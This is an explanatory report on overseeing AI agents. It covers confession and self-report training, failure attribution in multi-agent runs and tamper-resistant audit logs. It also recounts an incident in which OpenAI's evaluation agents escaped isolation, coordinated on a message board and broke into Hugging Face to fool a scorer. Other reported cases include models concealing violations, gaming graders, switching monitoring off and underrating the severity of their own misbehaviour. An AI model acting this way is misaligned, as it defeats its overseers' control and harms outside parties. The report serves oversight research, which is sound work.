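The separation matters because a model that loses task reward by confessing may get a higher total reward by lying. Suppose an accurate confession gets a reward of 1, and a false denial gets 0 if the grader detects it, which happens with probability q, and 1 otherwise. After cheating, the model gets 1 by admitting it and 1 − q on average by denying it, so admitting gets the higher reward whenever the grader has any chance of detecting the lie. If admitting also reduces the model's task reward by c, it gets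 1 − c for admitting, which is higher only if q is greater than c. With q = 0.3 and c = 0.5, the model would get 0.5 by admitting and 0.7 by denying, so training would teach it to deny.

The calculation assumes that the grader accepts true admissions. The method also has a limit: if the grader can never spot a false denial (q = 0), the model has no incentive to tell the truth. OpenAI's researchers suggest that honesty has the further advantage of taking less effort than keeping up a lie.

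The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking and tested it on tasks meant to provoke cheating, scheming and ignored instructions. In one task, the model had to write a letter alternating between sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words. It wrote sentences of the wrong length, labelled them "(12)" or "(18)" anyway, and then admitted in its confession that it had missed the counts. Another task was to write a script that took essentially no time to run, which is impossible. In 11 of 12 evaluations, the model confessed to its misbehaviour at least half the time. As training went on, its answers got better at fooling a weak judge while its confessions became more accurate, as expected when confessions are rewarded separately.

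The Decoder also reports a false-negative rate of 4.4%, where a false negative is a case in which the model broke a rule and then hid it. This appears to be a share of all tests. If so, the model hid a larger share of its violations. For example, if it broke a rule in 20% of tests, it hid 22% of its violations. The figure also excludes false confessions, which would take up reviewers' time.

The researchers usually attributed failed confessions to unclear instructions. If they are right, in most of these cases the model didn't recognise that it had broken a rule, and the remedy is to write clearer instructions, as it would be for a badly written refund policy. That explanation is plausible, but a model that misread a rule would write much the same confession as one that settled on a convenient reading. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept, as Quartz reported, and presents it as a way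 to diagnose misconduct, not prevent it.

### Training for honesty in other ways

Another method takes fewer resources and aims only to make the model more willing to admit what it has done. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer and then admitted it when asked. They then tested the original and trained models on tasks with a second aim, such as booking only American Airlines flights regardless of price, and told them to keep that aim secret. When asked, the original model denied having a secret aim every time. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and falsely claimed to have one in at most 1% of cases.

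Practice with simple factual errors carried over surprisingly far, though the model could easily recognise its secret aim because the aim was written in its instructions. The model also admitted to having been given the aim whether or not it had acted on it, so a reviewer would still have to check what it did. The training didn't make the model any less likely to carry out the aim.

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on to a model's weights that stays off while the model works, then switches on to review what it wrote. Training the add-on to be honest therefore can't affect the work, whereas training a model to confess changes the same weights that do the task. They tested the add-on on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in its grading and never to admit it. The model admitted none of the affected answers without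 the add-on, but flagged 96.6% of them with it, while wrongly flagging 4.7% of clean ones. A separate model that only read the answers caught 46.1%, so the add-on seems to draw on something that an outside reader can't see. Each version was trained only once, and the figures are for the best of several prompts.

False confessions can be much more common than in these two studies. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned models about four traits that nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of answers, while two Qwen models did so in no more than 2.5%. A reviewer also can't judge a confession by how detailed it is, because a false one can be specific and convincing. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no hidden aim described specific plans to maximise engagement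 and collect data, and the wording of the question largely determined the details.

### Reporting during the run

A confession comes after the answer, which is too late to hold a payment. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) tested whether models would report their own misbehaviour while still working. They used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6, without training them to report it.

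The tests covered sycophancy, reward hacking and bias, with 50 cases of each. In the sycophancy cases, a maths or science problem came with a hint that might sway the answer. In the reward hacking cases, the problem came with a similar hint that looked like a leaked answer. In the bias cases, the model gave advice, for example on personal finance, and had access to stored facts about the user such as their age. A separate model, GPT-5, read each complete session and decided whether misbehaviour had occurred and how severe it was.

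Each agent had a tool that opened a channel to an AI monitor and another that opened one to a human. To use either, it had to name the misbehaviour, rate its severity, quote the passage concerned and explain its choice of monitor. Matching tools closed the channels. The instructions said that the agent should open a channel when it detected misbehaviour of its own, and then put different amounts of pressure on it to do so:

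| Instruction about the tools | Reports as a share of cases that warranted one |
|---|---|
| Use is optional, with no reward or penalty | About 16% |
| The agent must use at least one tool | About 87% |
| The agent's evaluation depends on using one | About 147% |

The last figure exceeds 100% because agents also reported when GPT-5 had found nothing to report. Pressure therefore produced more reports without making them more informative. When told to use a tool, gpt-oss-120b reported in about 72% of cases, although only about 57% warranted a report.

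Across all conditions in Golchin and Wetter's study, agents reported 478 cases that GPT-5 had rated medium or high severity, but labelled 474 of them low. No agent labelled any report high. The headline finding that models never reported high-severity misbehaviour should therefore be read more narrowly. The agents either concealed or failed to see how serious these cases were, but they did give a reviewer something to look at. A retailer that used its agent's own severity ratings to choose which reports to read would have missed almost all of them.

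Most agents also chose to report to the AI monitor rather than the human. When Golchin and Wetter offered a junior, a senior and a lead human monitor, the junior got the most reports and the lead almost none. They conclude that agents look for the most lenient monitor. That may be right, but people also take small matters to junior colleagues, and the agents were calling nearly everything small. More worryingly, in a version where the first calls to a channel failed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro switched monitoring off in 47% of runs with two channels, while Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in at most 3%.

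Unwillingness and poor recognition probably both contributed to the low reporting, and the experiment can't separate them. Golchin and Wetter interpret it as unwillingness because these models are good at using tools, but an agent that can call a tool may still not recognise what it should report. For example, an agent that tailors its financial advice to a 68-year-old may consider that good advice. The models correctly labelled only about 50% to 78% of the bias cases they reported, and mostly called the rest sycophancy.

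### Why the two results are compatible

The two studies asked different things of different models:

| | Confessions | Reports during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model earned rewards for accurate reports | None for reporting |
| Prompt | A direct request after every answer | A standing instruction to report if needed |
| What the agent has to do | Go through its instructions one by one | Notice a problem while working on something else |
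| Typical violation | Breaking an instruction or cheating on a task | Letting a hint or a personal detail sway the answer |

A model could do well on the first and badly on the second, just as someone who fills in an expenses form truthfully may never contact the finance department to report that they overspent on a taxi. The percentages aren't comparable either, because the 4.4% measures hidden violations and the 16% measures reports.

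Training may account for much of the gap. Golchin and Wetter cite *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* (Lee, Yueh-Han and Korbak, 2026), in which agents learned to call a tool when they were scheming. This reduced undetected scheming more than comparable external monitors did. The obvious next experiment is to test whether a model trained on confessions uses the optional tools.

### Exploits stated in working notes

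Agents sometimes disclose an exploit without being trained to. In *Infinity Machine*, Ganesan (2026) ran agents on research problems and used a program to score each solution. Agents exploited weaknesses in the scoring four times, and in two of these incidents they described the exploit in their own reports before Ganesan saw it in the scores.

One of the two concerned a contest to build a neural network that adds ten-digit numbers with as few parameters as possible. Within 2.5 minutes, an agent got the count down to one by rewriting four of the parameters as constants in the code, which the scorer didn't count. The agents disclosed this loophole in their final message, where they had been asked to list risks for a reviewer. The other concerned a search for planets in telescope data. An agent noted that "extra credit lies in uncapped single events and duo transits" and submitted 279 claims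 of those kinds.

Neither statement is a confession in OpenAI's sense. The planet note is a plan for scoring well, and its author may not have seen it as a violation. A search of the notebooks for words such as "cheat" or "violation" would have missed it, but a person who knew the purpose of the scoring would have noticed it. The contest disclosure depended on a question, and "What might a reviewer object to?" may be easier to answer than "What did you do wrong?" because the agent doesn't have to accept that it did anything wrong.

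Two out of four is too small a sample to estimate a rate. The four are also only the incidents that came to light, and Ganesan did not systematically audit the traces for attempts to read hidden data or escape the test environment. Still, someone had to read the notebooks to follow the research, so getting the warning took almost no extra work.

### Acting on reports and on silence

The retailer could ask the refund agent for a report after every run and include the current policy with the request, in case the limit is no longer in the agent's context. For each rule, the agent would state whether it complied and why it thinks so, then add any doubts and anything a reviewer might question. The reports should all go to the same reader, and the agent should not be able to turn the reporting off. The retailer should also avoid penalising the agent for what it admits, for example by treating admitted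 violations as failures in training, because that would bring back the cost c from the calculation above and teach the agent to deny violations.

A reviewer can then check an admission against the trace, which usually takes less time than searching the trace without one. Admissions also seem more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build other agents, the records contradicted none of the 21 final reports of failure or partial completion. The nine reports they did contradict were all claims of completion. Claims of success were also unreliable in the data from Smyth and colleagues. There, 409 incomplete reviews were presented as complete and only 366 reviews were complete, so more than half of the claims of completeness were false.

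How much silence is worth depends on how often the agent reports. Let v be the share of runs with a violation, s the share of violations that the agent reports, and f the share of faultless runs in which it reports one anyway. The chance that a silent run contains a violation is

v(1 − s) / (v(1 − s) + (1 − v)(1 − f)).

Suppose 5% of runs contain a violation, and the agent reports 16% of its violations (s) and falsely reports one in 1% of clean runs (f). A report then raises the chance that a run contains a violation from 5% to 46%, but silence lowers it only to 4.3%. If the agent reported 90% of its violations, silence would lower the chance to 0.5%. If s were still 16% but f were 20%, roughly the rate at which Llama falsely confessed, the chance after a report would be 4%, slightly lower than if the agent had reported nothing.

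The retailer can estimate s and f on cases whose outcome it already knows, as it would when testing a monitor. Until s is high for the violations that matter most, a run without a report should go through the monitor and the random checks like any other.

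## Find the step where a failed run went wrong

A monitor's alert or an agent's report may show that a run failed without showing where. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for finding the faulty step and the agent responsible for it. The step a developer notices first is often not where the run went wrong.

### Why the first symptom comes late

In this invented run, the retailer has split the work of handling refunds between two agents. A customer wants her money back for a faulty lamp she bought in March.

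| Step | Agent | Action and result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order agent | Searches for the customer with a mistyped email address and finds nothing |
| 2 | Order agent | Corrects the address and finds two orders, a lamp in March and a chair in May |
| 3 | Order agent | Passes on the number of the May order |
| 4 | Refund agent | Reads the policy and confirms that faulty lamps qualify |
| 5 | Refund agent | Asks the payments tool to refund the lamp, and the tool replies that the order contains no lamp |
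| 6 | Refund agent | Sends the same request twice more |
| 7 | Refund agent | Tells the customer that she can't have a refund and closes the ticket |

The run went wrong at step 3, which looked like an ordinary handover. The refund agent's error message at step 5 and its retries at step 6 stand out more in the log. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that a traditional program throws an exception where it fails, while an agent can make a bad decision silently and show the consequences many steps later.

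*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "downstream contamination" for the way an early error leads to later ones. In one example, a wrong click at step 12 took an agent's browser to an irrelevant page, and its later attempts to recover also failed. A detector that scores each step separately tends to pick one of those failed attempts instead of the wrong click.

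Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive step with a thought experiment. Take a failed run τ, replace the mistaken action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps go right. If Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, the decisive step is

t* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ with step t corrected) = 0.

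More than one step can meet this condition. The refund agent could still have saved the run at step 6 by asking for the order number again, so steps 3 and 6 both qualify, and the definition selects the earlier one. But taken literally, the definition selects step 1, because a run with no mistakes from step 1 onwards also succeeds. Annotators have to use their judgement to exclude mistakes that the agent had already repaired.

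*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) defines the critical step as the earliest failure from which the agent doesn't recover. In one example, the step labelled by Zhang and colleagues is a failure that the agents recovered from by switching from web browsing to reading files. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file or path. The two definitions can therefore give different correct answers for the same run.

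In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs. They found 381, or between seven and eight per run, but only one error in each run was critical. Agents later repaired 62% of the others, and another 7% did no harm. We therefore can't assume that either the first or the last error in a run is the critical one.

### Who&When and its first results

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When to test whether language models could find the decisive step. It contains 184 failed runs by agents answering questions that often require web searches or files. In 126 of them, a program had assembled a team of agents for the question. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents. Each run is labelled with the responsible agent, the decisive step, and a plain-language explanation of the mistake.

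Three experts labelled the runs in three rounds. They first divided the runs among themselves and marked the labels they were unsure of, which made up 15% to 30% of their first labels. They then discussed those labels until everyone was persuaded, rather than taking a majority vote. Finally, each expert checked another's labels. The work took about 84 hours.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model to find the mistake in a log: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. The best results in 2025 were 53.5% for naming the agent responsible and 14.2% for naming the step where the mistake happened. On the Magentic-One runs, no method found the step more than 9% of the time, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

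### Constraints, dependencies and error histories

Newer methods divide the search into smaller judgements. AgentRx, which Barke and colleagues developed at Microsoft, tests each step against written constraints. It converts the log into a common format, then derives general constraints from the tool definitions and any written policy. At each step, it adds specific constraints based on the task and what has happened so far. Every constraint has a guard, which determines whether it applies to the step, and an assertion, which the step must then satisfy. For example, when an agent reports that 11 T-shirts are available, a constraint can require that number to match a recount of the shirts in the tool's reply. Code can check this constraint, while a language model checks those that require interpretation.

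AgentRx logs each violation with its step number and evidence. A language-model judge reads this log together with the run and a checklist of nine failure categories. It selects the first step whose violation is enough to explain the failure, and can dismiss a violation that is acceptable in context. In the lamp run, a useful constraint would require any order number passed to the refund agent to belong to an order containing the item. Step 3 would violate it, and the search result from step 2 would be the evidence.

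FALAT (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces dependencies between steps. It first outlines how the task should go, using the task description, the agents' roles, their tools and the incorrect final output. It doesn't use the run's intermediate steps for this outline, because a run can be coherent and still rest on an early mistake. FALAT then summarises the run at several levels of detail and looks for steps that depart from the outline.

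Next, it labels the relationship between each pair of suspect steps. A later step may build on the earlier one, repeat it, ignore it, correct it or introduce a new error, and an earlier step may also lead nowhere. In the lamp run, step 2 corrects step 1, so step 1 is no longer a suspect. Steps 5 and 6 build on the wrong order number, so FALAT traces the error back to step 3. It keeps up to three suspects and assesses whether correcting each one alone would have produced the expected outcome.

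TrajDebug follows each error from its first appearance to its effect on the outcome. It keeps an error only if it can quote both the agent's mistaken commitment and the instruction, earlier result or other text that the commitment contradicts. It then groups errors that contradict the same thing, so using the May order number at steps 3, 5 and 6 counts as one error that began at step 3.

TrajDebug next determines whether the agent corrected the error and whether the error affected the end of the run. An error counts as having an effect if it involved an irreversible action, had a lasting effect on later steps or the final state, or took more than half the run to repair. TrajDebug drops errors that the agent repaired in a few steps, such as the mistyped address, and unrepaired errors that had no effect. A language model then chooses the critical step from the remaining errors.

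### How often the methods find the right step

The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method named the exact step the annotators chose. The last two columns use TrajErrBench, a benchmark that Qi and colleagues created from 400 customer-service runs and 86 much longer coding runs. SOAP, the method from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, uses the internal activations of a separate language model to score each step, then adds some of the later steps' scores to the earlier steps they depend on.

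| Method | Reported by | Who&When, program-assembled teams | Who&When, Magentic-One | TrajErrBench, customer service | TrajErrBench, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt to Gemini-3.1-Pro | Qi and colleagues | 46.8 | 20.7 | 52.5 | 17.4 |
| AgentRx | Qi and colleagues | 41.3 | 25.9 | 36.3 | 5.8 |
| TrajDebug | Qi and colleagues | 48.4 | 22.4 | 52.8 | 24.4 |
| FALAT | Rafi and colleagues | 46.0 | 29.1 | | |
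| SOAP | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 47.6 | 34.5 | | |

All five methods do far better than those of 2025, but each still picks the wrong step about half the time or more. Their rankings are also less certain because some of the comparisons depend on few runs. TrajDebug's lead over AgentRx on the program-assembled teams is 9 runs out of 126. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested SOAP on half of each set, which included only about 29 Magentic-One runs, and used some of the labels from the other half to tune it.

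Strong models have also reduced the advantage of elaborate methods. On the customer service runs, a single prompt to Gemini-3.1-Pro does nearly as well as TrajDebug. However, TrajDebug uses a different model, which scored only 42.8% on those runs with a single prompt. TrajDebug's advantage is clearer on the coding runs, which average about 120 steps.

AgentRx may work better than its row in the table suggests. Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75% over earlier work at finding the step. They used GPT-5, while Qi and colleagues ran AgentRx on Qwen3-235B and scored it against labels based on the Who&When definition. With Qwen3-235B, AgentRx did slightly worse on average than a single prompt, so its constraints don't help with every model and task.

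*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports, from a search of the raw logs, that 26 of the 58 runs in the Magentic-One column ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25. A method can therefore score well on these runs by blaming the web-browsing agent when the content filter ended the run.

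### When the decisive step is ambiguous

These accuracies mean little if the labels are arbitrary. Researchers measure agreement between annotators with kappa,

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. For the critical step, the annotators of Qi and colleagues reached 0.91 on customer-service runs and 0.67 on coding runs. No two of the three annotators agreed in about 8% of the coding runs. Barke and colleagues report 0.89 on 30 runs, though this figure appears to reflect agreement on the type of failure more than on the step.

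So the objection is strongest for long, complicated runs, where developers most need help. High agreement also shows only that people applied the same rules consistently, not that correcting the step would have saved the run.

*AgenTracer* avoids part of this problem by creating labels through experiments. It replays failed runs with a step changed, which directly tests whether that step caused the failure. It also plants faults in runs, so their locations are known in advance, but these may be easier to find than the mistakes agents make on their own.

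Another answer is to stop assuming that every failed run has a single decisive step. In 34 of 95 runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues found a second, independent fault whose effects also reached the failure. FALAT's definition covers such cases because its target is the smallest set of steps whose correction would produce the right outcome, although its tests mostly involve single steps. A developer can also often tolerate some ambiguity. Whether the lamp run failed at step 3 or step 6, the retailer would benefit from checking the order before the handover and stopping the refund agent from repeating a rejected request.

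### What the agent's reasoning adds

If step 3 of the lamp run included a line such as "she must mean her latest order", the developer would know which assumption to correct.

According to labels from Qi and colleagues, the critical error surfaced in the agent's reasoning in 61% of customer-service runs and 57% of coding runs, more than in planning, action or any other phase. A log of actions alone might still show the effects of these errors, but it would leave out the reasoning text in which they appeared.

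A mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action is a reason to investigate a run, but a poor guide to where it went wrong. FALAT uses these mismatches to choose suspect steps. In TrajErrBench, however, about 98% of critical errors conflicted with the task or with something earlier in the run, and very few conflicted with anything in the same step. Wang, Wen and colleagues found mismatches in 43 of 95 failed runs, but the underlying faults had begun at many different stages.

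None of these figures measures how much accuracy a method would lose without the reasoning. Measuring this would take a comparison like OpenAI's test of monitors with and without the chain of thought. Developers also use an agent's inputs and context when debugging, so Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, criticise benchmarks that record only what agents produce. For example, without the search result from step 2, a developer couldn't tell whether the order agent had overlooked the March order or never received it.

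### Evidence that agents had but did not use

Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, mostly from Who&When, to see how errors spread. The fault typically entered 18% of the way through a run. In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs, it entered before the step that human annotators had called decisive, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent had the evidence and didn't act on it. In 41 of these 60 runs, agents never mentioned the evidence. In the other 19, they acknowledged it and carried on. For example, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Similarly, the refund agent received a message that the order contained no lamp and sent the request again.

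Noticing a problem didn't help much either. An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 29 runs, but none of the responses fully removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. A useful correction would therefore tell the refund agent that the order number is wrong, because telling it only to stop retrying would leave that number in place.

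These percentages need a human check, because a language model did the annotation and Wang, Wen and colleagues report no agreement figures between human annotators. Despite the title, most of the runs were short, and teams assembled by a program typically took about nine steps. The study also looked only at failed runs. Successful runs may contain plenty of contradictory evidence too, so the study doesn't show how many false alarms a monitor would raise if it flagged every contradiction.

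### Errors in successful runs

A developer who examines only failed runs will miss many faults. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 2,790 runs by agents that answer difficult questions through long searches. Language models proposed possible errors, and experts checked them against the trace. Of the runs that reached the correct answer, 36.9% contained at least one process error. The count included only unsupported or mistaken judgements that affected the route to the answer. It excluded failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes the agent had corrected.

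So a correct answer can rest on a lucky guess. If the same share applied to an agent that succeeded in 900 of 1,000 runs, about 332 of the successes would contain a process error, over three times the number of failures. The share for a refund agent could be quite different, because looking up an order is much easier than answering these research questions.

Outcome checks can also miss rule violations. The AgenTest results showed this, and *Willful Disobedience*, which presents another tool for evaluating agent traces, warns of the same problem. A developer should therefore review a sample of successful runs too.

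### Finding faults that recur across runs

One failed lamp refund might be a fluke, but 40 runs with the wrong order number would justify changing the handover. Reading that many traces by hand is slow. Barke and colleagues' annotators took an average of 22 minutes per run. A tool such as Docent, which *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* used to check its classifier, lets a developer ask the same question about every run. For the lamp refund, the developer could ask whether an agent passed on the number of an order that didn't contain the item.

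Searching this way requires some idea of what to look for, but grouping explanations of errors can reveal faults that nobody has named yet. Wang, Feng and colleagues had three language models explain each error in their own words, then merged similar explanations into larger and larger groups. After manual editing, they had 18 types of fault in six families, which they used to classify all the errors.

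A smaller group of faults can be more urgent than the largest one. Gaps in evidence were the most common fault in the research runs, but runs with missed checks or a badly chosen set of candidate answers were more likely to fail. A developer should consider both how often each fault occurs and how often runs containing it fail. Someone should also read several traces from each group, because similar explanations can describe faults that need different repairs.

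### Turning a diagnosis into a repair

Wink, a system at Meta described by Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), shows how a list of recurring faults can help agents while they work. The researchers began with hundreds of coding-agent runs that users had disliked and identified three classes of misbehaviour: departing from the user's request, getting stuck in loops, and repeatedly failing to use tools correctly. They then built language-model classifiers and ran them on 42,920 real runs. The classifiers flagged 29%, most often because the agent hadn't followed instructions or kept making faulty tool calls.

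Every few steps, Wink sends the trace so far to an observer while the agent keeps working. If the observer finds one of the known faults, it writes instructions on what to do and what to avoid, and Wink inserts them into the agent's conversation. In one case, an agent had started reviewing code by hand although the user had asked for a particular review tool. After Wink inserted a correction, the agent used the tool.

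According to a language-model judge, agents recovered in 90.9% of runs with one intervention and 79.1% of runs with several. The 90.9% is partly a result of how Nanda and colleagues divided the runs, since an agent that doesn't recover after one intervention is likely to receive a second and move to the other group. Across both groups, the rate was 85%. To count as recovered, an agent only had to make progress and not repeat the fault in the next 15 steps, which some agents would have done without help.

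A 15-day trial that split users' traffic at random measures the benefit better. With Wink on, the share of failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, the text processed per session fell by 5.3%, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. Working time fell by a similar amount, but that could be due to chance. These gains are modest compared with the recovery rates, but they are averages over all sessions, including those in which nothing went wrong.

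A diagnosis can also help with later tasks. Qi and colleagues used TrajDebug on a third of their tasks, collected its advice on the failed runs, and added that advice to the agent's instructions for the remaining 176 tasks. The agent completed 10 more of them than before. The gain appeared in all three task sets, but it is small and should be confirmed in a larger trial.

Huo and colleagues observe that developers often inspect traces without turning what they find into automated tests. After diagnosing the lamp run, the retailer could add a test that fails whenever the order agent passes on an order without the item. The test would show whether a later change to the model or instructions had brought the fault back.

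Agents sometimes ignore advice, as they did in 37% of a sample of runs that Wink failed to rescue. The retailer could guard against this by having the software reject the handover at step 3 until the order number matches the item.

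## Reconstruct an incident from the recorded reasons

Every method for finding the faulty step depends on the trace being complete and accurate. This is usually a safe assumption for one failed refund. It is less safe after an incident in which agents have harmed someone outside the company, because investigators may face hundreds of runs, with logs that have gaps or that agents tried to falsify.

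### What a record must contain

Suppose an auditor asks about the £240 refund six months later. By then the retailer may have changed the model, the policy and the instructions, so it has to answer from what it stored at the time.

| Question | What to store | What it would show in the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | The model and its version, the run, and a login that no other run uses | Which agent sent the payment |
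| On what information? | The exact text and tool results the agent had at each step, with times | Whether the £200 limit was still in its working context |
| For what stated reason? | The chain of thought from before the action, in full | The remark about the price per lamp |
| Under which rule? | The version of the policy and instructions in force, and any approvals | That the policy didn't define the amount |
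| What happened as a result? | The action as the receiving system logged it | A payment of £240 |

The last row adds information because the payments tool's own log shows what the tool paid, whereas an agent's trace shows only what the agent asked for and what reply it received.

The agent must not be able to alter any of this. If the refund agent could edit tickets, it could add a supervisor's approval after paying, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong. The retailer can prevent this by sending each entry to a store that accepts additions but no changes, under a login the agent doesn't have. It can also link the entries with a hash function H, which turns any text into a short code that changes when the text does:

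hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry and hᵢ its code. Because each code depends on the one before, changing an old entry changes every later code, and anyone who has kept a copy of the latest code elsewhere can detect the change. The chain doesn't protect against an entry that was false when it arrived. To catch false entries, the retailer needs a second record from a system the agent doesn't control.

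### Black boxes for robots, a standard and a law

Robotics researchers worked on this problem before language-model agents existed. In 2017, Winfield and Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) stresses that the box should store the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning in the moments before an accident. An investigator could then discover why the robot made the wrong decision and recommend a change. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) lists the other contents: what the sensors detected, the commands the robot sent to its motors, the positions of its joints, and the high-level decisions of its AI. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into a draft open standard that covers near misses as well as accidents.

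Investigators still need witnesses, because testimony can add things that no sensor records, such as what a user expected a device to do. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged a mock accident in which one volunteer wore a powered exoskeleton. Other volunteers interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, then considered their testimony alongside the black box data to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again.

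A language-model agent's chain of thought is the nearest equivalent to the internal states recorded in a robot's black box, but it is weaker evidence of why the agent acted.

IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, lets a buyer ask for such records in advance. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that the standard defines testable levels of transparency for five groups, including accident investigators. Developers can use it to assess an existing system or specify a new one. A retailer could therefore state in a contract how much its refund agent must reveal to an investigator.

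Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Article 12 doesn't mention an agent's reasoning, so a company could comply with it and still be unable to say why its agent acted. An ordinary refund agent and a hacking test inside a laboratory would probably both fall outside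 these duties.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running one such test, ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit a specified software weakness. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolating the agents from the internet and from each other. The agents got past both barriers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

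OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the same day. Two of the three work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and work with other agents, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents obtained private data and administrator-level access by using login details that other people had left exposed online and exploiting flaws in Hugging Face's systems.

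| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents in a shared software store |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store, and around this time an OpenAI team notices |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an evaluation whose agents are using a message board, and on-call staff advise that it needn't stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that someone has taken administrator control of the store and shuts it down |
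| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume with a rebuilt store |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A different alert leads OpenAI to investigate its evaluations |
| 20 July | OpenAI discovers that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses their part |

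On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login details among files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins after its own investigation, which also found the address of an OpenAI server. The two companies identified who had carried out the intrusion by comparing ordinary security records, without using the agents' reasoning. That reasoning became useful when investigators asked why the agents had acted as they did.

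### What the reasoning showed about motive and intent

Agents had downloaded private test data, which looked like theft of the answers. Before the two reports appeared, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* described the goal as stealing the solutions.

Wijk and colleagues read the chains of thought and concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would read their traces and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. The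 investigators could have learned about the break-in from a log of actions, but not about the mistaken belief that led to it.

The two motives often overlapped. A model classified the stated motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and found that 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' runs. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for around 60% and solutions or other runs for roughly 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI's report still describes the agents as looking for solutions online.

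The agents also wrote that their tasks were impossible, and other records support this. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved. Guarding the answers more closely would have done little when an agent already had the answer to an impossible task, so removing such tasks looks like the better fix.

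The reasoning also helps to distinguish a mistake from a deliberate violation, which the refund log could not do. Many agents acknowledged that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged this too, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the scheme of Slavkovik and colleagues, that is closer to direct disobedience than to an unintentional violation, and neither the agent's claim that the task was impossible nor its peers' behaviour justifies it.

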